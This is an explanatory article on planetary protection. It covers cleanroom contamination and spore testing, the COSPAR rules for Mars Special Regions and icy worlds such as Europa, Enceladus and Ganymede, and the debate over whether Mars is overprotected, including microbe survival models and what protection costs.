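People are the main source of contamination in a cleanroom. ESA's handbook *ESSB HB U 006* (July 2026) attributes more than 70% of it to personnel, though this figure is a rough illustration, not a measurement. Staff wear hoods, masks, gloves and full-body suits, but they still shed microbes.

Cleaning also favours microbes that can survive it. Researchers have found cleanroom microbes that can feed on the chemicals in cleaning products, so NASA advises rotating disinfectants that kill in different ways. NASA also warns in its handbook that birds, reptiles, rodents and insects can get in, and that swarms of flying insects at Cape Canaveral can cover the wrapping on spacecraft hardware while workers move it between buildings.

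Surveys that go beyond the spore test have found organisms it would probably miss. In 2013 Parag Vaishampayan and colleagues described *Tersicoccus phoenicis*, a bacterium found in a Florida cleanroom while NASA was preparing its Phoenix Mars lander, and in another in French Guiana. It doesn't form spores, so the test's heating step should kill it before anyone looks for colonies. Its discovery showed that cleanrooms can harbour unfamiliar microbes, but not that this one could grow on Mars.

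### Reading DNA instead of growing colonies

NASA is working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American measurement agency, to evaluate whether DNA analysis could supplement or replace the spore test, according to Benardini and colleagues. More than 75 people discussed methods for very clean spacecraft at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January 2026. NASA has planned an international workshop for November, whose aims include a common way of verifying results.

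Staff would extract DNA from a swab or wipe, sequence it and compare the sequences with a database. They could identify microbes that would never grow in the standard culture, and look for genes that might help an organism survive on Mars. This would bring the measurement closer to the danger the rules address.

NASA wants a method that works on samples of 1,000 cells or fewer. With so little to measure, stray DNA in the laboratory chemicals might make a clean spacecraft appear dirty. The test might also miss contamination if the extraction failed to break open tough cells. DNA can remain after a cell has died, so its presence doesn't prove that anything is alive.

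A better measurement would also need a new limit. COSPAR allows 300 spores per square metre, and nobody can convert that into an acceptable amount of DNA without knowing which cells are alive and which could grow on Mars. Until regulators set a new limit, sequencing is more useful for finding out what is on a spacecraft than for deciding whether it may fly.

### The bacteria in Surveyor 3's camera

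Bacteria found in the camera from Surveyor 3 are the nearest thing to an observed result of contamination. Apollo 12's astronauts brought the camera back in November 1969, after it had spent about two and a half years on the Moon. Scientists in Houston grew *Streptococcus mitis*, which commonly lives in the human mouth and throat, from foam inside it. They concluded that the bacteria had probably been there since before launch and had survived on the Moon.

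John Rummel, Judith Allton and Don Morrison disputed this in 2011 after examining the records of the laboratory work. They thought staff had more likely contaminated the foam while taking the sample. The workers had bare arms, and one had put a tool down on a non-sterile surface.

The later explanation seems more likely, because it requires only an ordinary laboratory mistake. Even if the original account is right, the bacteria survived inside a camera without growing on the Moon, which would not be evidence of harm. *S. mitis* also doesn't form spores, so the standard test would not normally have counted it. Scientists had the camera in a laboratory on Earth and still could not determine where the bacteria came from, and this would be much harder to do with a robot examining an old lander on Mars.

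### Why a clean record cannot validate the limits

Scientists can check whether contamination has affected an instrument by running it without a sample, as Curiosity's team did, but they have no comparable check for microbes growing on another world. There are at least three possible explanations for why nobody has reported such growth: the rules worked, the risk was always negligible, or microbes are growing where nobody has looked.

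The record so far fits all three. It would probably look the same if COSPAR had set the surface limit at 30,000 spores or 3 million. Undetected growth is hard to dismiss because no spacecraft has returned to an old Mars lander to look for Earth microbes around it.

Two kinds of evidence could help: surveys of old landing sites, and experiments on whether Earth microbes can grow in realistic Martian conditions.

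| Explanation | Expected at old landing sites | Expected in growth experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The rules prevented harm | Growth near the dirtiest spacecraft but not near clean ones | Growth in some realistic conditions |
| The risk was negligible | No growth near any spacecraft | No growth in any realistic conditions |
| Harm has gone undetected | Growth near spacecraft that met the limits | Growth in some realistic conditions |

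NASA has started with the experiments and models. *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars* (Cowing, 2026) announced a June meeting at which the agency sought guidance on which factors, alone or in combination, limit or promote growth on Mars. NASA then set up a team, M-FORCE, to recommend updated ranges for the probability of contamination, with work planned from September to November (NASA, 2026). This could narrow the estimate of risk considerably, but it cannot rule out growth in some unusual place whose conditions nobody has thought to reproduce.

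A survey of landing sites would be more direct. The wreck of the Soviet lander Mars 2, which may have spilled microbes when it crashed, would be a useful target. If microbes were growing there but not around a Viking lander, the case for sterilization would be much stronger. Finding none at either site would suggest that the risk is small, though only for similar ground. Benardini and colleagues want new models partly to assess how contaminated Mars already is, but modelling would not replace a survey of the sites themselves.

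The visiting spacecraft would bring its own microbes, so scientists would need to know what each lander had carried. NASA's standard encourages missions to plan for identifying and storing microbes grown from flight hardware. A later team could compare the stored microbes' DNA with anything it found on Mars. But those collections contain mainly microbes that grew in the standard culture test, so the organisms the test misses would also be the hardest to trace.

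## Stricter rules for wet places on Mars and for icy worlds, 2000 to 2026

COSPAR relaxed its rules for most Mars landers in 1994, when Mars seemed too dry for Earth microbes to grow. Within a few years, NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter photographed gullies that looked as if water had recently run down them, and NASA's Galileo spacecraft found evidence of an ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Scientists again had to consider that a spacecraft might reach somewhere its microbes could multiply, and COSPAR wrote stricter rules for such places.

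### Special Regions on Mars

In April 2002, COSPAR and the International Astronomical Union held a workshop on contamination rules in Williamsburg, Virginia. According to *Planetary Protection and Mars Special Regions* (Rettberg, Anesio and colleagues, 2016), the workshop led to a new mission category, IVc, for spacecraft that enter a Special Region. A Special Region is a place where Earth microbes might multiply or where Martian life probably exists, but nobody has yet had grounds to name a place of the second kind.

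COSPAR now defines the conditions for growth as a temperature of at least −28°C and a water activity of at least 0.5, both at the same time. Water activity measures how much of the water in a material organisms can use. It is 1 for pure water and about 0.75 for a saturated solution of table salt. Some brines stay liquid in extreme cold but are too salty for any known microbe.

Scientists argued for years over which places on Mars counted as special. In 2006 a National Academies committee concluded that the available data could not distinguish them from ordinary ones. It advised NASA to treat every landing site as special until better measurements arrived, which would have meant Viking-level treatment for all Mars landers and undone the 1994 change. Because this would affect its programme, NASA asked a group of Mars scientists to define the term numerically. They looked about 100 years ahead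 and five metres down, the deepest they expected a spacecraft to penetrate. In 2007 a COSPAR meeting agreed with them that the data were good enough to make the distinction.

NASA had sought a second opinion because the first was expensive, which is a reason to examine the second carefully. But the second group gave numbers that later reviewers could dispute, and those reviewers lowered the temperature limit several times. Coustenis and colleagues listed the changes in slides for a National Academies committee in December 2025.

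| Year | Review | Coldest known growth | Temperature limit | Lowest water activity with known growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Mars scientists advising NASA | −15°C | −20°C | 0.62 |
| 2007 | COSPAR meeting | −15°C | −25°C | 0.61 |
| 2014 | Second group of Mars scientists | −18°C | −23°C | 0.605 |
| 2015 | US and European review | −18°C | −25°C | 0.605 |
| 2015 | COSPAR meeting | −18°C | −28°C | 0.605 |

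The temperature limit fell by eight degrees. Three of those came from a drop in the lowest temperature at which growth had been recorded, and five came from doubling the safety margin from five degrees to ten. All five reviews set the water activity limit at 0.5. The lowest water activity at which growth has been recorded has since dropped to 0.585, which has narrowed that margin.

The 2014 group sorted Martian features into special, non-special and uncertain, and treated the uncertain ones as special until someone showed otherwise. NASA and the European Space Agency each wanted an independent check, so the National Academies and the European Science Foundation formed a joint committee. In its *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015), the committee accepted 29 of the group's 45 findings unchanged and rejected only one.

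The joint committee was more cautious about maps. Orbiters cannot detect the tiny pockets in which a microbe might live, and nobody knows whether it would take one cell, ten or a million to start a population. The committee therefore recommended using maps only to illustrate the idea and assessing each landing site separately, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go. It also proposed that missions treat any confirmed source of methane on Mars as a Special Region until proven otherwise, because organisms might be producing the gas.

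One of the committee's proposed changes loosened COSPAR's definition, from regions where Earth organisms "may be able to replicate" to regions where they "are likely to replicate". COSPAR uses the second wording today. The change would have had little effect under the committee's proposal, since uncertain places still received the strict treatment.

### The streaks near Curiosity's route

The best-known uncertain features were recurring slope lineae, dark streaks half a metre to five metres wide that run down steep, warm slopes. *HiRISE observations of Recurring Slope Lineae (RSL) during southern summer on Mars* (2014) uses orbital photographs to describe how they lengthen in the warm season, fade in the cold one and return in later years. Seeping water or brine would explain this behaviour. Stillman (2014) suggested that if shallow fresh water was feeding one group of streaks, those streaks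 might be among the best places on Mars to look for living organisms.

By 2016, scientists had identified possible streaks on Mount Sharp, which NASA's Curiosity rover was climbing, within a few kilometres of its planned route. NASA had barred Curiosity from Special Regions after engineers opened its box of sterile drill bits before launch, and the joint committee had just advised treating such streaks as Special Regions until proven otherwise. The rover could therefore photograph the streaks from a distance, but its operators could not drive it up to one to test whether it was wet.

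The rules had made the places of most interest to biologists the hardest to visit, because a wet place that might support Martian life might support Earth microbes too. The restrictions also made the classification hard to correct, since the most direct way to show that a streak was dry was to go there.

Scientists learned more about the streaks from orbit instead. In 2017 researchers reported that the streaks end on slopes about as steep as those where sliding dry sand comes to rest. Water should run on to gentler ground. Mars Daily's *Recurring Martian Streaks* reports their conclusion that the streaks were flows of sand, possibly triggered by small changes in the moisture held by salty grains. If that moisture comes from the air, it is unclear why only some slopes have streaks.

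The rules had probably kept Curiosity away from dry sand. Some science was lost, but not much, because the rover could still study the rest of the mountain and carried no instruments designed to detect living organisms. If the streaks had been wet, a rover carrying tens of thousands of spores could have contaminated them before a mission with such instruments arrived. The rules may continue to limit research on the streaks. Rich Zurek, the project scientist for NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, said that fully understanding them would probably require a visit, which would probably still need special precautions.

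### Steering Galileo and Cassini away from the moons

NASA first protected the moons of Jupiter and Saturn by steering spacecraft away from them. Engineers had not sterilized Galileo, which they built before anyone had strong evidence of an ocean on Europa. By 2003 it had little propellant left, and without steering it might eventually have hit Europa. On 21 September 2003, controllers destroyed it by sending it into Jupiter's atmosphere.

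Cassini presented the same problem at Saturn. Its observations had revealed plumes of water vapour and ice erupting from the moon Enceladus, which made Enceladus a place of scientific interest that an accidental crash could have contaminated. Controllers steered the spacecraft into Saturn on 15 September 2017, while it still had enough propellant for them to control it.

Both missions were near their end, so little science was lost by disposing of the spacecraft. Biologists also did not have to estimate how long a microbe might survive in the ice. The disposals relied instead on predicting a spacecraft's path, which navigators can do far better than anyone can predict growth on another world. The method works only while controllers can still steer, and it cannot be used for a spacecraft meant to land on the moon being protected. NASA still uses orbits to protect Europa. Benardini, Lalime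 and colleagues (2026), in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, reported that Juno, which has orbited Jupiter since 2016, can no longer hit Europa by accident on its planned course.

### A limit borrowed from Mars

In 2000 a US National Research Council committee proposed that each mission to Europa should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever putting a single living Earth organism into the moon's ocean. COSPAR adopted this limit, and workshops later extended it to other icy bodies.

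The committee had chosen 1 in 10,000 to match COSPAR's 1964 recommendation for landers. According to a later National Academies report, the historical literature does not record why COSPAR picked that figure. The report overlooks the Florence panel's reasoning, though that concerned a long series of landings on Mars, not an ocean under kilometres of ice.

The 2000 committee updated the Sagan and Coleman method to show how a mission could meet the limit. It divided microbes into four types by their resistance to radiation and multiplied a series of factors to estimate the risk from each type. It added factors specific to Europa, such as the chance of surviving the radiation around the moon and the chance of landing at an active site. In the committee's example, the combined risk from the four types was 3.8 in 100,000, a little over a third of the limit.

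### The decision tree of 2012

A second US committee rejected this method in the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012), mainly because several of the factors depended on one another. For example, radiation kills microbes on the way to Europa and again near Europa, and the cells that survive the first exposure are likely to be the ones that can survive the second.

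Suppose that one microbe in 1,000 tolerates heavy radiation. If engineers treat the flight and the time near Europa as independent hazards, they multiply 1 in 1,000 by itself and expect one survivor in a million. If the same hardy cells survive both, as many as one in 1,000 could remain. These numbers are invented, but in the 2000 example the two radiation factors together reduce the number of microbes by a factor of between a million and 100 billion.

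The National Academies committee also pointed out that all the microbes on a spacecraft land in the same place. Most of the survivors may reach the ocean if the craft lands in an active area, where the surface exchanges material with the ocean, but even a heavily contaminated craft may do no harm if it lands elsewhere. The committee thought that scientists could estimate the chance of hitting an active area reasonably well, but could not estimate most of the other factors to within a factor of ten.

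It proposed replacing the multiplication with seven yes-or-no questions about the destination and the mission:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any chemical element that Earth life needs?
3. Are its physical conditions too extreme for Earth life?
4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years below 1 in 10,000?
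6. Would a lack of complex nutrients stop microbes that radiation and drying had damaged?
7. Would heating the spacecraft to 60°C for five hours kill every type of microbe that could grow there?

A "yes" to any of the first six questions would excuse the mission from everything beyond routine cleaning and microbe counts, while a "yes" to only the seventh would require just the mild heating. If every answer was "no", engineers would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours, much as NASA had done with Viking, or redesign or cancel the mission.

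The tree would stop teams from multiplying several doubtful numbers to produce a reassuring one. But a simple "yes" would hide how confident the scientists were, and a mission that narrowly failed every question would face the same baking as one that failed them all badly. The committee also still relied on probability, because its fifth question kept the limit of 1 in 10,000.

COSPAR did not adopt the tree for outbound missions, although it already used a similar set of questions for returned samples. NASA also continued to calculate the risk. In autumn 2018 it brought experts together to examine the inputs to the risk model for Europa Clipper, including radiation and how quickly Europa's surface turns over, according to *Protecting ocean worlds* (2022). Clipper launched in October 2024 under the 1 in 10,000 limit.

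### What counts as an icy world

Before January 2026, COSPAR's strict categories covered only two icy bodies, Europa and Enceladus. Five others, including Ganymede and Titan, were in a provisional class called Category II*, and mission teams found its special conditions confusing. Twenty more were in ordinary Category II. The new policy treats all 27 as icy worlds.

COSPAR defines an icy world as a body with enough mass to be nearly round and an outermost layer that is mostly water ice by volume. The outermost layer means the crust, so Titan qualifies despite its coating of organic material. Comets and small irregular moons do not qualify. The Panel chose "icy" over "ocean" because a body without an ocean might still have slush or warm ice in which Earth organisms could grow.

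Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, is a borderline case because parts of its surface may not be mostly ice. Neveu (2024) commented on the Panel's first proposal in *Thoughts on suggestions by COSPAR PPP to update the PP policy*, asking what would be lost by lowering the required share of ice from 50% to 20% to include Ceres. COSPAR kept the 50% requirement but included Ceres anyway, calling this a conservative choice.

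*Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration* (Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Science Foundation, proposed a different definition of icy worlds. It would cover bodies that probably have an ice-rich layer and may once have had enough heat to keep water liquid for long periods. This definition is closer to the real concern and would include Titan and Ceres without extra notes. But COSPAR's definition is easier to apply, because astronomers can observe a distant body's shape much more easily than they can reconstruct its thermal history.

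### Temperature instead of liquid water

Under the earlier rule, teams had to calculate the chance of contaminating liquid water beneath the surface of Europa or Enceladus. They must now consider any environment warmer than −28°C, the same limit COSPAR uses for Mars. They can leave out water activity because ice at −28°C has a water activity well above the 0.5 limit.

The new test excludes liquid that is too cold for Earth organisms, such as some brines below −40°C, but includes ice that is warm enough for them, even if nobody has detected liquid there. Researchers have found organisms living in relatively warm ice on Earth, which supports including such ice.

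The surfaces of these moons are far below the temperature limit for microbial growth. Europa's equator reaches only about −143°C at midday, and Enceladus is colder still. A microbe that lands on the surface can grow only if something carries it down to warmer ice or water, so the calculation depends mainly on how readily material moves from the surface to the interior.

### Two calculations

To move a mission from the strict default category to Category II, its team must show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment above −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The team must include the chance of hitting another moon of interest in the same system in this estimate, and assume the worst angle and speed of impact. It can ignore ice that the crash warms briefly, unless the crash opens a path to warmer layers below.

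The first calculation tracks only hardware, not microbes, so cleaning the spacecraft cannot improve the result. A team whose result exceeds the limit must then calculate the chance that a living organism reaches such an environment. The limit is again 1 in 10,000, but the team can now include how cleaning, radiation and the force of the impact reduce that chance.

Suppose that an orbiter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering hardware to warm ice. It fails the first test by a factor of ten. It can pass the second if its engineers show that, when hardware does get there, the chance of its carrying a living organism is below 1 in 10:

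1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

This arrangement addresses part of the 2012 criticism. The first test relies on spacecraft paths and geology, which the committee thought scientists could estimate best, and treats the spacecraft as a single object whose microbes arrive together. The second test brings back the multiplied survival factors that the committee distrusted. Neveu had suggested limiting the chance of an "inoculation event" instead of the chance that a single microbe arrives. COSPAR now uses his term but still defines it as the arrival of one viable organism.

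COSPAR also expects Europa and Enceladus missions to remain in the strict categories, because both moons may have easy routes to the interior. Tobie and colleagues support this, citing models in which contamination reaches a subsurface ocean in less than 1,000 years through the cracks near Enceladus's south pole or Europa's broken "chaos" terrain.

### JUICE at Ganymede

The European Space Agency's Jupiter Icy Moons Explorer (JUICE), launched in April 2023, shows how a mission can qualify for Category II. It will finish its work in orbit around Ganymede and is expected to crash there. According to COSPAR, a 2013 study by Olivier Grasset and colleagues found that material from such a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach an environment above −28°C, for a range of impact conditions.

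The calculation for Ganymede then has two main parts:

Chance of contamination within 1,000 years ≈ chance of impact × chance that material reaches warm ice in that time

The probability of impact is close to 1. If 7,000 years is a firm minimum, the second probability is zero and so is the product, so the team does not need to know how many microbes are aboard or would survive. Even if transport were six times faster, it would take about 1,170 years and the mission would still pass.

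This argument depends on how confident geologists can be in the minimum time material would take to descend through Ganymede's ice. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had misunderstood the ice and that material could descend within 1,000 years, the risk would be ten times the limit. A range of model results does not by itself rule out such an error. Ganymede is still a good candidate for lighter treatment, since scientists have no clear evidence that its surface connects with its ocean. JUICE's planned flybys of Europa need a separate calculation, because Ganymede's slow-moving ice does not protect Europa.

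The outcome also depends on the 1,000-year period. The standard that the US committee proposed for Europa in 2000 covered contamination "at any time in the future", so a delay of 7,000 years would not have been enough to meet it. The 1,000-year period has already begun, and about 950 years of it would remain for a lander that reached Enceladus in 2050. A shorter period makes compliance easier, and a permanent one might rule out missions because of ice movements that nobody can predict.

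NASA took a similar approach with Dragonfly, a rotorcraft due to launch to Titan in 2028. The mission's team considered several ways material might move from Titan's surface to its ocean and estimated the chance of microbes reaching the ocean at less than 1 in 10,000, which qualified the mission for Category II.

### Tighter, looser or only clearer

The Panel's first proposal was stricter about returned samples than the final policy. In *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds*, Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed containing every sample from an icy world. After further comments, Doran and fellow Panel members instead recommended the six questions already in use for small bodies, and COSPAR accepted the recommendation. Neveu had pointed out that the first proposal set a numerical limit on contaminating an icy world but none on releasing material from one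 on Earth, and the final policy also has no limit on such a release.

| Change in January 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strict category by default for all icy worlds | Tightens the rules for 25 bodies by shifting the burden of proof |
| 1,000-year period for all icy worlds | Tightens the rules for bodies other than Europa and Enceladus |
| −28°C in place of liquid water | Loosens the rules for very cold brines and tightens them for warm ice |
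| Formal definition of an icy world | Mostly clarifies, though it brings in Ceres |
| Two calculations in place of Category II* | Mostly clarifies |
| Six questions for returned samples | Adds a test where there was none, but a looser one than the Panel first proposed |

The new default will probably change paperwork more often than hardware. Europa and Enceladus already had strict rules, and many missions elsewhere may be able to return to Category II with a calculation like the one for JUICE. The harder cases will be bodies scientists know little about. Only Voyager 2 has visited Uranus, and Tobie and colleagues list its moons among the largest gaps in knowledge. A team planning a Uranus mission may struggle to show that the ice there moves slowly enough, and may find it easier to keep the spacecraft from hitting the moons.

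## The argument that Mars is overprotected, 2000 to 2026

While COSPAR was writing stricter rules for wet places on Mars, some scientists and engineers were arguing that the planet already had too much protection. In the summer of 2000 the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin wrote in the Planetary Society's magazine that neither human exploration nor returned samples would threaten life on either world. That November the magazine printed replies under the title "No Threat? No Way!" (The Planetary Report, 2000), including one from John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer. According to a critic's blog post, Science 2.0's *No Simple Genetic Test to Separate Earth From Mars Life*, Zubrin also often argues in his talks that mixing Earth and Martian microbes wouldn't matter, because biologists could tell them apart by sequencing their DNA.

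In *The overprotection of Mars* (2013), Fairén and Schulze-Makuch focused on the rules for outbound spacecraft. They thought Earth bacteria had probably reached Mars already, on debris from ancient impacts or on earlier spacecraft, and that any native organisms would easily fight off these poorly adapted arrivals. Schulze-Makuch's employer, Washington State University, quoted them as saying that protection was making missions to search for life "unviable". Rummel and Catharine Conley, who by then held his old post at NASA, replied in the same journal. Conley also told Scientific American (*Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*) that anyone who wants to study life elsewhere has to avoid bringing Earth material.

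Four years later, in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017) argued that robots should search the planet thoroughly over the next 10 to 20 years, before people arrived. Agencies and companies were planning to send people in the 2030s, who would bring far more microbes than any robot, yet no mission had made exploring Special Regions one of its scientific goals. SpaceNews reported that the proposed search would include Special Regions, using spacecraft that might be less clean than the rules allowed.

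Rummel and Conley (2017), in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight*, replied that robots needed precautions now because they were becoming more capable. Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2018), in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, answered them point by point but, unlike Zubrin, agreed that the rules for samples returned to Earth should stay.

### Meteorites and old spacecraft

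Asteroid impacts throw rocks off one planet, and some of the rocks eventually land on another. If living microbes have travelled from Earth to Mars in this way, a few more on a rover might change very little.

However, Rummel and Conley cited an estimate that material travels from Mars to Earth about ten times as often as in the other direction. To escape Earth, a rock has to be thrown off by an impact at more than 11 kilometres per second, compared with about 5 for Mars. GPS Daily's *Tough microbe study backs idea of life moving between planets* describes a 2026 experiment in which a hardy microbe survived pressures like those of an impact that blasts rock off Mars. The result makes the journey to Earth more plausible, but the experiment didn't test the harder launch from Earth or show that anything could grow on arrival.

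Even if Earth life reached Mars long ago, it would have evolved separately since then, and biologists would badly want to study it. Bacteria newly carried from a Florida cleanroom could interfere with that research. Natural exchange would mean that the two planets have not been biologically isolated, but it would not show that new contamination is harmless.

The claim about earlier spacecraft has a similar gap. Scientific American gave the Viking landers as the example, although NASA had baked them to sterilise them. Most later landers flew without that final bake, so they are more likely to have carried microbes. But contamination at one landing site does not mean the whole planet is contaminated, and other sites may be thousands of kilometres away. Sagan and his co-authors answered the same argument in 1967, when Bruce Murray made it about Soviet probes.

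### Whether Earth life would die on Mars

In their 2018 reply, Fairén and colleagues compared Earth microbes with tropical parrots. A dozen Asian parrots released in the Venezuelan rainforest might start an invasion, but in Antarctica they would die within hours. On this view, cleaning spacecraft achieves little because the microbes that technicians kill would have died on the journey or on Mars anyway.

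Rummel and Conley argued in 2017 that researchers keep discovering life in extreme places on Earth that resemble Mars. Fairén's group replied that nobody had shown an Earth microbe living under all the conditions of the Martian surface at once. Rummel and other colleagues had made much the same point in an earlier paper, noting that most experiments combined no more than two or three of these conditions.

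The lack of an experiment supports neither side, but later work suggests that Martian conditions are harsher in combination than separately. For example, *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) reports that perchlorates, salts found in Martian soil, kill bacteria more effectively under ultraviolet light. It also notes that soil can shelter microbes from that light.

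The parrot comparison works well for the open surface of Mars, but Fairén's group wanted to send rovers into Special Regions, where Earth microbes might grow. The group thought this objection was muddled. Rummel and Conley had conceded that nobody had confirmed a Special Region and that the best candidates, such as deep aquifers, were out of reach, so the group asked what the rules were protecting.

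The rules protect places that scientists cannot yet classify, which is frustrating when a site turns out to be dry, as the dark streaks near Curiosity's route probably did. However, the critics wanted to visit such sites because they might be wet, and a dirty rover could do harm if they are. That makes it hard to justify ignoring the chance of water when cleaning the spacecraft.

### How long microbes survive on old landers

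Grace Bischof and John Moores of York University in Canada have since estimated what happened to the microbes on spacecraft already on Mars. Their Mars Microbial Survival model covers 14 landing and crash sites and uses laboratory results for *Bacillus subtilis*, the bacterium Viking's planners also relied on. NASA's planetary protection programme paid for part of the work, according to York University's *York-designed tool predicts how microbes from Earth suvive on Mars*.

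Bischof's doctoral thesis, *Dust and Devils, Microbes and Mass Loss* (2026), gives the fullest account of the model. She counts a surface as sterile once the number of living microbes has fallen by a factor of a trillion. She estimates that the average spacecraft left Earth with about 2.1 billion microbes of all kinds, so a reduction of that size would leave roughly a 1 in 500 chance that any survived.

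| Part of the spacecraft | What kills the microbes | Martian days until sterile |
|---|---|---|
| Upper surfaces in full sun | Ultraviolet light | 1 |
| Undersides | Indirect ultraviolet light | 46 to 140 |
| Interior kept at 40°C | Warmth and low pressure together | 8 |
| Interior kept at 0°C | Warmth and low pressure together | 100 |
| Interior kept at −40°C | Warmth and low pressure together | 2,000 |
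| Unheated interior | Low pressure alone | More than 16,500 |

The last figure, nearly 25 Martian years or about 46 Earth years, is only approximate. Bischof also says that low pressure alone cuts the number of survivors by at most a factor of about four each Martian year, which would sterilize the interior in about 20 Martian years.

Press accounts of how long microbes could survive on Mars can mislead on the units. Universe Today's *How Long Could Earth Microbes Live on Mars?* quotes the published paper, in *The Planetary Science Journal*, as giving "up to 25 yr" without specifying which planet's years. The article does specify Martian years elsewhere, as does *Estimating the Forward Contamination of Mars with a Microbial Survival Model* (Bischof, Moores and colleagues, 2025). The distinction matters because COSPAR wants Mars kept clean for 50 Earth years after each launch, and microbes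 deep inside a dead lander could stay alive for up to 25 Martian years, or about 47 Earth years.

Only three of the spacecraft, the Soviet Mars 2, Mars 3 and Mars 6, have been on Mars long enough for low pressure alone to have sterilized them. Bischof thinks Pathfinder, Phoenix, Mars Polar Lander, Beagle 2 and Schiaparelli are among those most likely to hold living microbes. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch were therefore probably right that spacecraft have already taken live Earth organisms to Mars. But the survivors are probably shut inside hardware or buried in soil, and the model estimates how long they last, not whether they could grow.

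The results for sunlit surfaces also depend on the surfaces staying clean. At the Phoenix site, a single layer of soil grains a quarter of a millimetre across would block enough ultraviolet light that sterilizing the surface beneath would take most of a Martian year. For toxic soils, Bischof extrapolated the estimates to a full Martian year from one measurement made after seven days.

Other organisms may be tougher than *B. subtilis*. *Survival of NASA Cleanroom Microbial Isolates Under Simulated Space and Martian Conditions* (2026) reports that fungal spores survived several of the conditions they would meet on the way to Mars and on its surface. Cleaning procedures focus on bacterial spores, so they may miss these fungi. In June, Andrews (2026) introduced ESA's own model in *Assessing the Risk of Mars Contamination* and said that no existing model could reliably assess the risk.

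This research may make protection cheaper, because sunlight could replace some of the cleaning. Schuerger, Schwendner and colleagues found in *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) that time in low orbit around Mars could reduce microbes on a spacecraft's exterior to the required level, though dust and clumping slow the process. Sunlight would kill few microbes inside a drill or a sample chamber, where contamination is most likely to ruin a search for life.

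### Telling Earth life from Martian life

Fairén's group qualified Zubrin's point about DNA, saying that genetic comparison would work only if Martian life was genetically similar to life on Earth. In that case, staff could identify the microbes in their cleanrooms before launch and recognize them if they turned up on Mars. For other kinds of life, the group proposed looking for complex sugars, fats and peptides (short chains of amino acids).

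Rummel and Conley doubted that comparing sequences could definitively distinguish Earth microbes from Martian ones, since Martian life might have no DNA or RNA. They also warned that if it did, it might exchange genes with Earth microbes. Fairén and colleagues called this a contradiction, but the two concerns don't really conflict, because nobody knows which possibility is true and a rule written now has to cover both.

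Genetic tests would help distinguish contamination from Martian life. If an instrument on Mars found a sequence matching a common skin bacterium, scientists could safely attribute it to the spacecraft. A strange bacterium that matched nothing in the cleanroom records would be harder to trace, because the standard culture test leaves those records incomplete.

The natural exchange argument makes this case harder still, because if rocks have carried life between the planets, an unfamiliar bacterium with ordinary DNA could be a Martian relative of Earth life or an uncatalogued microbe that arrived on the spacecraft. Billions of years of separation would probably leave obvious genetic differences, but a more recent transfer might not. Tests for fats or sugars wouldn't settle the question, because those molecules carry no genetic record of their origin.

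### What protection costs

Fairén told Scientific American that planetary protection could easily double the cost of a mission dedicated to searching for life. ESA has since estimated that protection took up to or around 5% of total mission cost for its Mars landers Beagle 2, Schiaparelli and the forthcoming Rosalind Franklin rover, and well below 1% for its JUICE orbiter. Sinibaldi (2026) presented these estimates to COSPAR's Panel in January, in *Testing the hypothesis*.

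More than half of the landers' share went on facilities and developing new methods. Later missions can sometimes reuse part of this work, but Beagle 2's cleanroom, which may have taken 10 to 15% of that mission's cost, was too small for the next rover. Rosalind Franklin has needed about 12,200 microbial tests, and around nine engineers and five laboratory technicians have worked on its protection during its development. JUICE needed only about eight months of extra staff time, partly because it already needed vaults to protect its electronics from radiation.

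Sinibaldi works in ESA's safety office, and the agency's contracts prevented him from publishing the sums behind the percentages, so outsiders cannot check them. Deciding what to count is also hard, because Rosalind Franklin would need extremely clean sampling equipment for its own science even if COSPAR had no policy.

The 5% also pays for less sterilization than Fairén had in mind. Engineers are keeping Rosalind Franklin's sampling equipment sterile, but the rest of the rover has to meet only the ordinary lander standard. According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, a paper on the mission, entering a Special Region would have meant sterilizing the complete lander and rover, as NASA did with Viking. Fairén's group quoted an earlier paper as saying that most spacecraft designers thought this would be "extraordinarily expensive" with modern electronics.

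Viking is still the best evidence on that kind of mission, and sterilization accounted for an estimated 5 to 15% of its cost. If protection doubled a mission's cost, it would make up half the total, more than three times the highest estimate for Viking. Fairén's figure is therefore probably too high, although modern electronics might be harder to sterilize with heat than Viking's were.

### Missions that nobody proposed

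An agency's accounts cover only the missions it paid for. If a team gives up on a promising wet site because the whole lander would need baking, the accounts show no cost. Planetary protection could therefore make up a low percentage of spending on the missions that flew and still cause a large loss to science.

Fairén and colleagues asked why, if sterilization was affordable, nobody had flown a true life-seeking mission since Viking. Rummel and Conley's explanation was that Mars scientists were "not convinced" that such a mission was a high priority. Fairén's group disagreed and listed many published proposals for detecting living organisms. These proposals are evidence that scientists were interested, but not that an agency had rejected a mission because of sterilization costs. Viking's failure to find organic compounds may also have made a second attempt seem unlikely to succeed.

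Rosalind Franklin, which ESA (2026) plans to launch in 2028, is weak evidence that the rules deter missions. Its designers ruled out Special Regions, but they were looking mainly for traces of ancient life and had chosen a landing site for that purpose. Curiosity is a clearer case, because the rules stopped it from driving up to a streak that scientists wanted to understand. To measure the wider effect, someone would have to find the proposals that teams dropped or redirected because of the rules.

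In 2021 a National Academies committee saw an opportunity for a "more permissive approach" at some Martian sites. It left out missions that search for life, the kind Fairén wanted, because it assumed they would need stricter controls anyway.

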